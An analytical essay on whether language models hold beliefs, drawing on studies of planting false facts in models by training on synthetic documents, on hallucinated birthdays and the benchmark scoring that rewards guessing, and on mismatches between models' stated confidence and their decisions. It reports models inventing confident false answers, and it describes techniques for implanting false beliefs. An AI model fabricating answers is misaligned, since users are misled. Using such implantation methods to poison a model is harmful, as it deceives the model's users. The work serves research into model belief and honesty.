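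Under the coherence principle, an interpreter can't credit the edited model with a firm belief about where the Eiffel Tower is, because any city she chooses will conflict with some of its answers. If she counts true answers instead, and asks enough questions about the Champ de Mars and the Seine, the count favours Paris and "Rome" is a single error. The humanity principle requires her to explain that error, and the edit explains only why the model outputs the word "Rome". As with the hiccup that turned "Sydney" into "Sid", the answer is better read as a misstatement than as a mistaken belief.

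### Planting a fact with forty thousand documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, asked how deeply models believe facts that researchers implant in them. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and 24 false claims. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

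They compared three ways of planting such a claim:

- They put it in the model's instructions. Another model wrote 20 persuasive versions, and they kept the one that worked best.
- They edited the weights directly, one sentence at a time, with a newer relative of the Eiffel Tower method.
- They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that took the claim for granted. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't keep bringing the subject up.

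Chalmers distinguishes dispositional beliefs, which you have even while asleep, from occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment. In a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional beliefs and momentary activity would encode occurrent ones. Instructions in the prompt change only the activity, but training changes the weights, so the new belief, if it is one, should still be there in the next conversation.

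Slocum and colleagues tested generality, robustness and internal similarity to genuine knowledge. To test generality, they gave the models tasks where the claim was relevant but not mentioned. A model that had learned about the cakes might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Another model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false claim or with the truth. The instructions and the documents both did well on these tasks, except with the most absurd claims, while direct edits did badly.

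The researchers also put the models under pressure. They told the models that they had recently learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a passage that took the claim for granted, and had a second model argue against them for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often gave up the claim. Models trained on the documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. In a separate test, letting a reasoning model think for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference to whether it kept the claim, and it changed sides partway through in at most 10 percent of cases.

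Slocum and colleagues examined the models' internal states with probes like the one in the Othello experiment. They trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted claims. For most kinds of claim, the probe classified the planted version as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim came from documents or from instructions. But the instructed models abandoned the claims under pressure, so this probe can't by itself show that a model believes something. It may give the same result for something the model is only supposing.

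Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a harder test, planting 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model. They searched for any single direction in the model's internal activity that separated truths from falsehoods in general, including on subjects the probe had not been trained on. The resulting probe picked out most of the planted falsehoods. The researchers point out that this need not mean the model disbelieves those claims, because the probe may have detected something else about the invented documents, such as how often they describe the claim as surprising.

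### The facts that did not take

The outcome depended heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Kind of claim | Example | What happened after training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Recent event, after the model's training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | It took, and the harder probe missed every such claim |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | It took, and the harder probe missed three claims out of five |
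| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | It took in behaviour, but the harder probe detected it |
| Absurdity | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | It took in some answers and not in others, and the probe detected it |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the untrained model already tended to accept the false versions of recent events. Those were often versions in which nothing dramatic had happened, which made them easy to accept.

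The model trained on the false law of gravity did not fully adopt it. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Absurd claims also required a larger number of different documents. For one such claim, belief on open questions was 80 percent after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50 percent when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training. In general, the probability that the original model gave to a false claim was a good predictor of whether training would make the model believe it.

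Later work on smaller models supports the same conclusion. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about many false facts, each with its fact stated in a special place in the prompt, aiming to make it believe any new fact put there. On simple questions, the share of answers that relied on a new false fact without saying that it came from the prompt rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Absurd facts remained hard to plant, and under pressure the model abandoned a planted fact more easily than a model trained on documents about that fact.

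They also counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle of the network while it processed a false statement. These words were prominent in the original model. In a model trained on one planted fact, they were prominent for other false facts but not for the planted one. This is evidence against the misstatement reading, since a model that privately rejected the claim should show some sign of it. However, Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes the claim, and they warn that penalizing the model for mentioning the prompt may only have taught it not to mention it.

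*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the general problem that checking whether a model holds a planted belief requires the same methods as checking whether an ordinary model has a belief. In both cases, the model might be playing a role. Someone who denies that the model believes the planted stories about recent events, on the grounds that no machine has beliefs, should also deny that it believes the facts it learned in the usual way. The harder probe could not distinguish any of those stories from genuine knowledge.

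Under the coherence principle, the mistake reading is right for most of the false claims that were successfully planted, because the model acts on them, draws consequences from them and defends them. The misstatement reading suits the model that went along with its instructions and dropped the claim when challenged. Chalmers lists supposition, accepting something for the sake of argument, as an attitude distinct from belief, and it describes this model well. The guess reading comes closest for the model with two laws of gravity, which has no settled belief about which law is correct, although it isn't guessing when it gives either answer.

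### Can a planted error be explicable?

Deliberate deception is one of the best explanations we have for a false belief, so an error can be explicable even when somebody caused it on purpose. Karl's forged maps are an example. Grandy's interpreter would accept that explanation as readily as Lewis's would, since we would have believed the maps too. Whether such an error is explicable depends on how the deception worked.

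The model was trained on 40,000 documents that give the oven temperature for cakes as 450°F, but also on a large part of the internet, where the figure is 350°F. It is therefore fairer to compare it with an experienced cook who finds many new books that all say 450°F than with someone who has read only those documents. Many cooks would change their minds. Few physicists would change their minds about gravity after reading any number of articles, and the model did not reliably accept the false claim about gravity either. In these two cases, the model responded to evidence much as people do.

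Other experiments by Slocum and colleagues show the limits of the resemblance. They put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Belief in the absurd claims fell, but belief in the more plausible ones hardly changed. A longer notice that listed which parts were false had much the same result. The model could recognize that the documents were false when asked, but it absorbed them anyway. Making the invented experts more or less credible also made no difference.

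Someone who reads 40,000 pages, each headed by a warning that it is false, doesn't normally end up believing them, though people do sometimes keep relying on information after learning that it was wrong. If the warnings are part of the model's position, then we would not have made its error in that position, and Lewis's assumption that people respond to evidence in a common way doesn't hold for this model. We can still explain the error by its cause. Training adjusts the weights to make the text more probable whether or not it carries a warning, and this explains the recipes and the budgets as well as the one sentence about ovens.

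That is enough for the simpler version of Grandy's rule, which requires only the fewest unexplained errors, but not for the version that requires us to interpret others as having minds like ours. An interpreter who holds to the stricter version should accept the mistake reading for the unlabelled documents and hesitate over the labelled ones. The labelled case is closer to that of the man with the brain injury, whose false belief has a known cause but isn't one we would have reached from what he sees.

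Slocum and colleagues also found a way to prevent the belief from forming. They trained the model on invented conversations and instructed it throughout to pretend that the false claim was true. Without that instruction, the model went back to stating the truth.

### When a false belief spreads

An entrenched false belief is a problem for an interpreter who counts true answers. The model that is wrong about cakes also gives false answers about the recipe, the smart oven and the bakery's budget. The better it does on the test of generality, the more false answers it gives, and the more reason Wilson's interpreter has to look for another meaning.

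Suppose she asks 20 questions about cakes, and 8 of the answers depend on the oven temperature. With ordinary meanings, 12 answers are true. If "cake" means pizza, which does bake at about 450°F, the 8 become true, but most of the 12 about icing and birthdays become false. If "450" means 350, all 20 are true, but the model's claim that 450 is half of 900 becomes false. She could let "450" mean 350 only when the subject is cakes, but Davidson's interpreter would reject this for the same reason he rejects a special meaning of "capital" for Australia. He can attribute the false belief to the model, along with everything that follows from it, because the model's beliefs still match ours on what a cake is.

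Planting a fact seems to do modest damage to the model's other beliefs. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, it left scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics about the same, but models trained on a single planted fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones.

A false law of gravity would be a harder case. Under an inverse cube law the planets would not keep to stable orbits, so a model that applied the law consistently would have to give up much of astronomy. At some point Davidson would doubt that its word "gravity" was about gravity, as he doubted that the ancients who believed in a flat earth had beliefs about the earth. An interpreter who looks for coherence would instead conclude that the more consistently the model applied the false law, the more clearly it believed it.

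These experiments have not produced such a model. The one that learned the false law used it for calculations but rejected it on reflection. Both difficulties may well arise because gravity is connected to so much else the model has learned. Those connections make a false belief about gravity hard to plant, and if the belief did spread, they would also make us doubt that it was still about gravity.

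## An invented birthday: a confident answer without evidence

A model that claims we use 10 percent of our brains has read that claim many times. Models also answer confidently when they have read almost nothing on a question, and then an interpreter can't trace the error to false text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with such a case. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with the day and month only if it knew. On three attempts in May 2025, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

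They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all wrong. ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon, while DeepSeek said Harvard and Meta's Llama said MIT. All three titles were plausible for a computer science dissertation.

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to both rounds of training. After the first round, a model lacks some facts and tends to guess at them. Developers could train it out of guessing in the second round, but the tests they use to compare models reward guesses.

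### Gaps in the training text

Suppose a tiny training text states birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three obscure people once each. Three of the ten statements are about someone who appears only once, so the share of such statements, which Kalai and colleagues call the singleton rate, is 0.3.

The singleton rate roughly estimates how often the next statement would be about somebody new. We can see why by removing each of the ten statements in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same person. They do for Einstein and Curie but not for the three obscure people, so in three cases out of ten the removed statement is about somebody new. Kalai and colleagues credit the idea to Alan Turing.

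After the first round of training, a model imitates its training text, so roughly three in ten of its birthday statements will be about people whose birthdays it has never read. Birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only guess, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. About three in ten of its birthday statements will therefore be wrong, even though everything it learned from was true. It may well remember the three birthdays it read once, which we count only to estimate how many others it never read.

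Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent, such a model satisfies

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the singleton rate, *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. With a singleton rate of 0.2 and 100 million examples, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 0.18, minus *δ*. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.90 and the bound is useless. They also prove that a perfectly calibrated model can get its error rate down to about 0.201 in the larger case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

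Calibration here is a weak requirement. It concerns only the answers to which the model gives more than a certain small probability, and *δ* is the difference between how often the model produces one of these answers and how often one appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues compare this to asking whether a weather forecaster's average forecast matches the share of days on which it rains. They expect *δ* to be small after the first round of training, because if the two frequencies differed, scaling those probabilities up or down would reduce the average penalty, and training would already have scaled them.

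The proof links producing true answers to recognizing them. We can turn any model into a classifier that counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid and invalid answers. If nothing in the training text bears on someone's birthday, the classifier is wrong half the time, so the model is wrong nearly all the time.

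Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include questions or the option of declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) reports that one form of that result gives no information when the training text is too large compared with the number of possible unseen statements, and that Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption to remove this limit.

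Hallucination is not inevitable, despite the earlier paper's title. A program could answer a fixed list of questions, reply "I don't know" to all others, and never invent a birthday, but it would imitate ordinary text badly and so be badly calibrated. The bound applies to models after the first round of training, and DeepSeek's chatbot had been through the second as well. Kalai and colleagues explain why it still invented dates by looking at how developers score models.

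### Why guessing pays

Many exams give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so it beats a blank however small *p* is. For an unknown birthday, *p* is 1/365. Over a thousand such questions, a candidate who always guesses can expect about three points, while an honest one who leaves them blank gets none.

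If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*k*. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and setting *k* to *t*/(1 − *t*). Declining to answer scores 0, so guessing has the higher expected score exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9, though the paper mistakenly gives 2 for the threshold of 0.75.

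| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (an unknown birthday) | 0.003 | −0.995 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For the birthday, a penalty of 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer would cancel the advantage of guessing. But nine of the ten popular language model tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

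OpenAI's web page *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. If we count only right answers, the older model scores higher, 24 to 22. If we also subtract a point for each wrong answer, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores −4.

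The argument about scoring shows that developers have a reason to prefer models that guess, but not that this reason made any particular model guess. OpenAI's figures suggest that developers can train a model to decline often while losing few right answers. Letting a model search the web also helps, but, as Kalai and colleagues point out, the usual scoring still rewards a guess when the search fails.

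### Three dates and no belief

An interpreter who follows the agreement principle starts from the sentences a model holds true. If she supposes that DeepSeek-V3 held "3 July" true, she has to attribute a false belief to it, and its other statements about Kalai are equally true whether she attributes this date to it, another date or none. By contrast, when Wilson's interpreter attributed to Charles the false belief that Caesar married Boadicea, he did so to make Charles's other four statements true.

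The interpreter can't avoid attributing an error to the model by taking the name to refer to someone else. The first answer is true of the millions of people born on 3 July, but nobody was born on all three dates. She would find the most agreement by concluding that the model believes none of the dates. The principle rules this out, because she must take as given the sentences a speaker holds true.

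Under the coherence principle, the interpreter can't attribute belief in all three dates, since a person has only one birthday. She could say that the model forms a new belief in every conversation, but that wouldn't help her predict the fourth answer. It is simpler to attribute a low credence to each date, such as 1/365. These credences are coherent, since they add up to 1 over the year, and they lead her to expect three different dates. She can still attribute some firm beliefs to the model, such as that Kalai was born on only one day.

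Three different answers are fair evidence that the model doesn't strongly favor one date. If it had given one date a probability of 0.9, three random draws could all differ only if that date came up at most once, which has a probability of 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1³, or about 0.03. If it gave every date the same probability, three draws would all differ about 99 percent of the time. A weaker preference is harder to rule out, because with a probability of 0.5 for one date, three draws could still all differ up to half the time. The wording was the same on each attempt, so phrasing can't explain the variation.

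If the user goes on to ask for Kalai's star sign in the same conversation, a model that has said 3 July will probably say Cancer, and one that has said 15 June will probably say Gemini. This consistency may make the date look more like a belief, but we would expect it even if the model only supposed the date to be right, because the earlier answer is now part of the text that the model continues. If the model believed the date, we would expect it to give the same date in a new conversation.

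Under the humanity principle, a natural explanation comes from comparing the model to a student taking an exam. A student who doesn't know a date writes one down anyway because a blank scores nothing, and most of us have done the same. On this explanation the model is guessing, so the interpreter has no false belief to explain.

The comparison is imperfect, because the user asked for the date only if the model knew it. If a friend asked us the same thing, with no marks at stake, we would say we didn't know. So we can explain the answer from the model's position only if we count its training as part of that position. Kalai and colleagues describe models as always being in "test-taking" mode, whereas people learn outside school to admit uncertainty.

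A student who guesses usually knows that she is guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity, and its own answers about how sure it is, help predict whether its answer is right. If this was true of DeepSeek-V3's answers about birthdays, the model resembled the student. If not, it was more like a patient with memory loss who makes up a past without noticing, and the comparison with an exam explains where the habit came from but not what the model took itself to be doing.

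### The same wrong date every time

Suppose instead that the model says 3 July in all of a hundred conversations. The coherence principle now seems to support attributing a single belief to the model, but the model could give the same answer for several reasons.

One setting makes the software always pick the most probable token. If the model gives 3 July a probability of 0.004 and every other date slightly less, the answer will always be 3 July. *Language Without Propositions* points out that this setting makes a model overconfident. An interpreter who sees only the answers would mistake nearly equal probabilities for a firm belief. She can correct the mistake by switching to random sampling or by looking at the probabilities.

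A test that doesn't penalise wrong answers also rewards a guesser for making the same guess every time. A candidate with a credence of 0.4 in Sydney, 0.35 in Canberra and 0.25 in Melbourne has an expected score of 0.4 if she always answers "Sydney". If she picks each city as often as her credences suggest, her expected score is 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts for GPT-4, an OpenAI model. After the first round of training, the probabilities it gives to multiple-choice answers match how often it is right, but after the second they no longer match well. A probability close to 1 may therefore reflect the second round of training more than the evidence.

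The interpreter could tell a settled guess from a belief by varying the penalty for wrong answers. A model that believes the date should still give it when a wrong answer loses nine points, while a model that is guessing should decline. This is like inferring credences from bets. It works only if the model takes the penalty into account, and DeepSeek-V3 did not follow even the much simpler instruction to answer only if it knew.

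If the model passes this test and also gives the right star sign and age for someone born on that date, the mistake reading becomes the best one under the coherence principle. Under the agreement principle, the date is then one false belief among many true ones, as "Sydney" was. Under the humanity principle, the interpreter still has to ask why the model gives 3 July. A web page with the wrong date, or another man called Adam Kalai, would make the error as easy to explain as the guidebook reader's. If 3 July is an accident of training, the error has a cause, but the model never had a reason to believe the date, and a person with the same evidence would not believe it.

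### Indifference to truth

A person who guesses still wants to be right, but some philosophers doubt that a language model does. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who pay attention to the truth in order to hide it, and bullshitters, who don't pay attention to it at all. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells an audience that the people make their town wonderful, without knowing or caring whether this is true.

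In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense. If ChatGPT has no intentions, then it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, it intends to produce text that could pass for a person's, since its developers designed it to do this. They conclude that either way, it is indifferent to the truth of what it writes. They call this "soft" bullshit. In "hard" bullshit, the speaker also intends to mislead people about what it is doing. They suggest more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit too, because it presents itself as an ordinary partner in conversation.

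They also dislike the word "hallucination", because it suggests that the model has misperceived something and better inputs would fix the problem. The birthday fits their account well, since any date that looked like an answer would have done. But on their view a model's correct answers are bullshit too, so an interpreter still needs to explain why the model gives a new birthday each time but keeps saying that Paris is the capital of France.

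Fisher agrees that language models can bullshit but doubts that Frankfurt's definition applies so directly. Being indifferent and saying something may both require a mind. For example, stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" don't greet anybody. She proposes instead that a system bullshits if it answers a request for a fact with a claim it has not first assessed for truth, which a mindless system could do. On this definition, whether a model bullshits depends on how its developers built it.

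In October 2023, ChatGPT gave Fisher a detailed story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to her that ChatGPT had started checking its answers. Two replies are weak evidence for this, since a model's answers to the same question can vary by chance. But unlike the broader charge of indifference, her definition can distinguish the invented birthday from an answer the model has checked.

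*Language Without Propositions* likens hallucination to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, since both involve indifference to truth, but it also finds an essential difference between a bullshitter and a language model. A bullshitter could speak truthfully if he wished, because he understands the standard he is ignoring. As part of a larger argument that models can't represent propositions, the article argues that a language model has no concept of truth, so it can't disregard truth, and its indifference is a feature of its design. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject the comparison. They argue that chatbots don't hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit when they get facts wrong, and that none of these metaphors helps us understand the mistakes.

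If a model has no concept of truth, it is also hard to interpret the invented birthday as a guess, because someone who guesses a birthday is trying to get it right. We could still call it a quasi-guess.

### Aiming at truth and missing

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has the concept of truth and aims at truth. Many philosophers who work on truth think that having the concept requires little more than seeing that "snow is white" is true just in case snow is white, which ChatGPT does easily. Cappelen and Dever reply that critics who have a more demanding concept in mind should explain what it is and why ChatGPT lacks it.

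It is harder to establish that ChatGPT has an aim. Hearts have the purpose of pumping blood because evolution selected them for it, and orange juicers have a purpose because somebody designed them for it. Cappelen and Dever think that neither model fits ChatGPT well, but that its training can give it aims in a third way. Training keeps the weights that score well and alters those that don't, much as evolution keeps useful organs. The training text comes from millions of people who were mostly trying to say true things. They argue that a network trained to produce similar text thereby acquires the aim of tracking the truth.

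The philosopher Emma Borg objects that models produce plausible falsehoods and then invent evidence for them, so the standard for their output is plausibility. Cappelen and Dever answer that people also make things up and defend false beliefs, yet most theorists still think people aim at truth.

This reply shows that a model could aim at truth and still hallucinate, but not that any model does. The argument from training is weaker than it looks, at least for the first round, which scores a model by how well it predicts text. In the example of the ten birthdays, the model that imitates best keeps producing dates for people it has never read about. If selection gives a system its aims, this selection seems to make it aim to write probable text.

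The second round offers better support. A test that gives a point for each right answer selects models for being right, and a model that doesn't know the answer can still gain points by guessing. A candidate who guesses "Sydney" because it seems the most likely city is not indifferent to the truth. So the scoring that encourages models to invent answers is also a reason to think they aim at true ones.

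Cappelen and Dever discuss a stranger case of an invented answer. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, an early version, for the world record for crossing the English Channel on foot. The response was that Dave Yeates had walked across the seabed at low tide in 1975, in about five hours and two minutes. When they then asked whether anyone could cross the Channel on foot, the response was no, with sensible reasons.

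They suggest that ChatGPT may have a strong compulsion to do what users ask. The usual scoring could produce such a compulsion. The question assumes that somebody has walked across the Channel, so no direct answer is true, and the model makes one up to comply. An interpreter who follows the coherence principle can then attribute to the model the belief that nobody can walk across the Channel, and treat the record as something it wrote only to satisfy the request. She can't do the same with the birthday, because when she asks again the model only gives another date.

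## Answers that change with the wording or under pressure

If a model invents a new birthday in every conversation, an interpreter has little basis for attributing to it a belief about its birthday. Answers usually vary less than that. A model may put a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30 percent, but recommend a test or advise against it depending on how the doctor words the question. Or it may name the right capital and then retract it because the user objects. The interpreter has to decide which of these answers, if any, express a belief.

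### Sixteen questions about the same case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, which they treat as a degree of belief, can account for many answers about the same case. This is a way of checking Goldstein and Lederman's proposal that a system has the beliefs that best predict its actions. They tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, on three kinds of case:

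- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given facts such as age, weight and salt intake from an American health survey
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, given what another player has seen so far (most players try to find the werewolves among them, who try to eliminate the rest)
- which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result

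They took 500 cases of each kind and asked each model 16 questions about every case. One question asks for a probability as a number, two ask for it as a multiple choice, and another asks for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

The other twelve questions spell out when to act, using four thresholds in three wordings each. For the 20 percent threshold, for example, the first wording is an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20 percent. The second is a statement that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third is a bet that wins four points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. Someone who cares only about the average result should start acting at 20 percent in all three, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1.

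Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, and that the probability the model states will be scattered around *z*. Each yes-or-no question also has a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and a sharpness *β*. To predict the answer, they turn *z* and the threshold into odds, so that 0.2 becomes 0.25 (1 to 4):

odds of "yes" = (odds of *z* / odds of the threshold)^*β*

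With a threshold of 0.2, this gives the following probabilities of "yes":

| Hidden number *z* | Sharpness 1 | Sharpness 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A model with a sharpness of 6 follows a rule almost exactly, while one with a sharpness of 1 only leans the right way.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the thresholds and sharpness from one set of cases. For each new case, they used some of the answers to estimate *z* and then predicted the others. They required "yes" to become more likely as *z* rises, because otherwise one number could have encoded any pattern of answers. They also tried a second hidden number and more flexible curves, but neither gave detectably better predictions.

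### How well one number predicts the rest

They scored the predictions by concordance and *R*². To compute concordance, they took pairs of cases in which the model's actual answers differed and counted how often the prediction put the two in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. *R*² measures how much the prediction reduces squared error, as a share of the error from always predicting the average answer.

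For the highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R*² was roughly 60 to 90 percent, whether Smolin and Wilder predicted the decisions from the probability answers or the other way round. The weaker models did much worse, though their decisions still tended towards "yes" as *z* rose.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three kinds of case, or two of the three wordings, and tested it on the third. Its predictions remained accurate for the best models, with an *R*² of about 0.6 to 0.8, but got worse for weaker ones. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90 percent of the predictive performance of all the other answers together. An interpreter can therefore largely determine such a model's degree of belief by asking for it.

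A simple program that calculates a risk score from a patient's age and weight and compares it with whatever threshold we set would also pass this test. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

### Wording and reasoning

The three wordings describe the same choice, so a model that follows instructions should have the same threshold in each. GPT-5.6 Terra came close. Weaker models' thresholds often varied with the wording, and many of these models required a higher probability before saying yes when the choice was worded as a bet. The higher threshold need not be irrational, since people who dislike risk also require better odds before they bet.

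Smolin and Wilder conclude that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, though not necessarily in the form of probabilities. These models' answers in all three wordings rise and fall together from case to case, as if they depended on the same thing, but the point at which a model acts changes with the wording. The answers can therefore still show which of two cases a model treats as more likely, even if they don't give a consistent probability for either.

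They also found that answers depend on the reasoning a model has just written. For 30 cases of each kind, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning without stating a probability, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically about half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning predicted answers given after another fairly well, but other answers given after the same piece were usually better predictors.

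This affects how an interpreter should collect evidence. If she asks a model about a Werewolf player in ten new conversations, some of the disagreement among its answers may arise because the model reasoned differently each time. Smolin and Wilder do not settle whether the belief belongs to the model in general or to a single run of it.

### Bets, searches and medical decisions

Other researchers have found much less agreement between what models say and what they do. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They began with a coin toss to check that the models understood betting. If the market puts the probability of heads at 0.25 and the coin is fair, someone who wants to maximize expected winnings should bet everything on heads, because its true probability is 0.5. Six of the seven models bet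 on the right side every time.

They then asked the models how confident they were in forecasts about real future events, and separately asked them to bet on those events at market odds. No model bet on the side its stated confidence favoured more than 79 percent of the time in any version of the test, and in many versions the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases. The models saw the market's odds only when they bet, so they may have revised their estimates before betting. But an estimate that moves part of the way towards the market's probability stays on the same side of it, so such a revision could explain smaller bets but not bets on the opposite side.

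Each model chose nearly the same sides in its bets whether Pal and colleagues told it to maximize money or the logarithm of money, a goal that favours caution. So the bets were consistent with each other, though not with the model's stated confidence. An interpreter who follows the coherence principle might reasonably trust the bets more than that confidence.

In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool that they had been told was reliable. They used it somewhat more often when they were less confident, but the relation was weak, and for some models close to zero. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap when wrong answers carry a penalty. The models' stated confidence was a useful guide to whether they were right, but they mostly kept answering even when, by their own estimates, declining was the better choice.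 This is a problem for an interpreter who hopes to separate beliefs from guesses by raising the penalty, since a model may answer whatever the penalty is.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026) used medical diagnosis instead of bets. They asked models for the probability that a patient was ill and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. Suppose a model gives 0.3 for each of a hundred patients but diagnoses only twenty of them. If those twenty are ill more often than the other eighty, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out.

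This happened with every model on every task, but the effect was usually small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced Yamin and colleagues' error in predicting illness by 5 or 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by about 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout, a weaker model. They also checked whether the models moved towards a diagnosis as the stated probability rose, and found a clear violation in only one of 16 combinations of model and task.

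Even if the model had a single degree of belief, we would expect its decisions to carry some information that its stated probability does not. If the stated probability is a slightly noisy measurement of that belief, the decision is a second measurement, and two measurements are more informative than one. When Smolin and Wilder estimated the belief from all sixteen answers and ran a similar check, they found only small violations in the strongest models.

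### Probabilities that break the rules

A model's answers can guide action well and still violate the rules of probability. Suppose a model says that 30 percent of patients like this one smoke, that 40 percent of the smokers are ill, and that 10 percent of the nonsmokers are ill. The overall probability of illness should then be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.19. Yamin and colleagues asked models for all four numbers in similar cases. The overall probability a model gave typically differed from the one implied by its other three answers, and by much more than it did for a simple statistical program. No model was best throughout, and those whose decisions matched their stated probabilities did not always do well on this test.

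Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways of getting a model to revise probabilities when it receives evidence. Some came close to the result Bayes' rule requires, and others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rules of thumb often led to better performance on the task.

A model's answer can be right even if it is incoherent with the model's other probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of patients have a disease and a test detects 90 percent of them. The test also gives a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy people, but the model believes the rate is 50 percent. After a positive test, the model's own figures give a probability of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.45), or about 0.17, while the correct figures give 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 0.5. If the model had simply learned that about half of patients who test positive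 have the disease, it would be incoherent but right. Chen and colleagues take their result as a sign that the models' underlying probabilities are inaccurate.

Two principles support attributing different probabilities here. The coherence principle supports 0.17, which follows from the model's other beliefs, while the agreement principle supports 0.5, which the interpreter believes herself. If the model acts on 0.5, the interpreter has a reason to attribute it even under the coherence principle, and to accept some incoherence elsewhere.

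### Do the results conflict?

Most of these studies compare different things.

| Study | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | Sixteen answers about one case | One number predicts them well in strong models |
| Yamin and colleagues | Stated probabilities and medical decisions | Mismatches everywhere, small in the strongest models |
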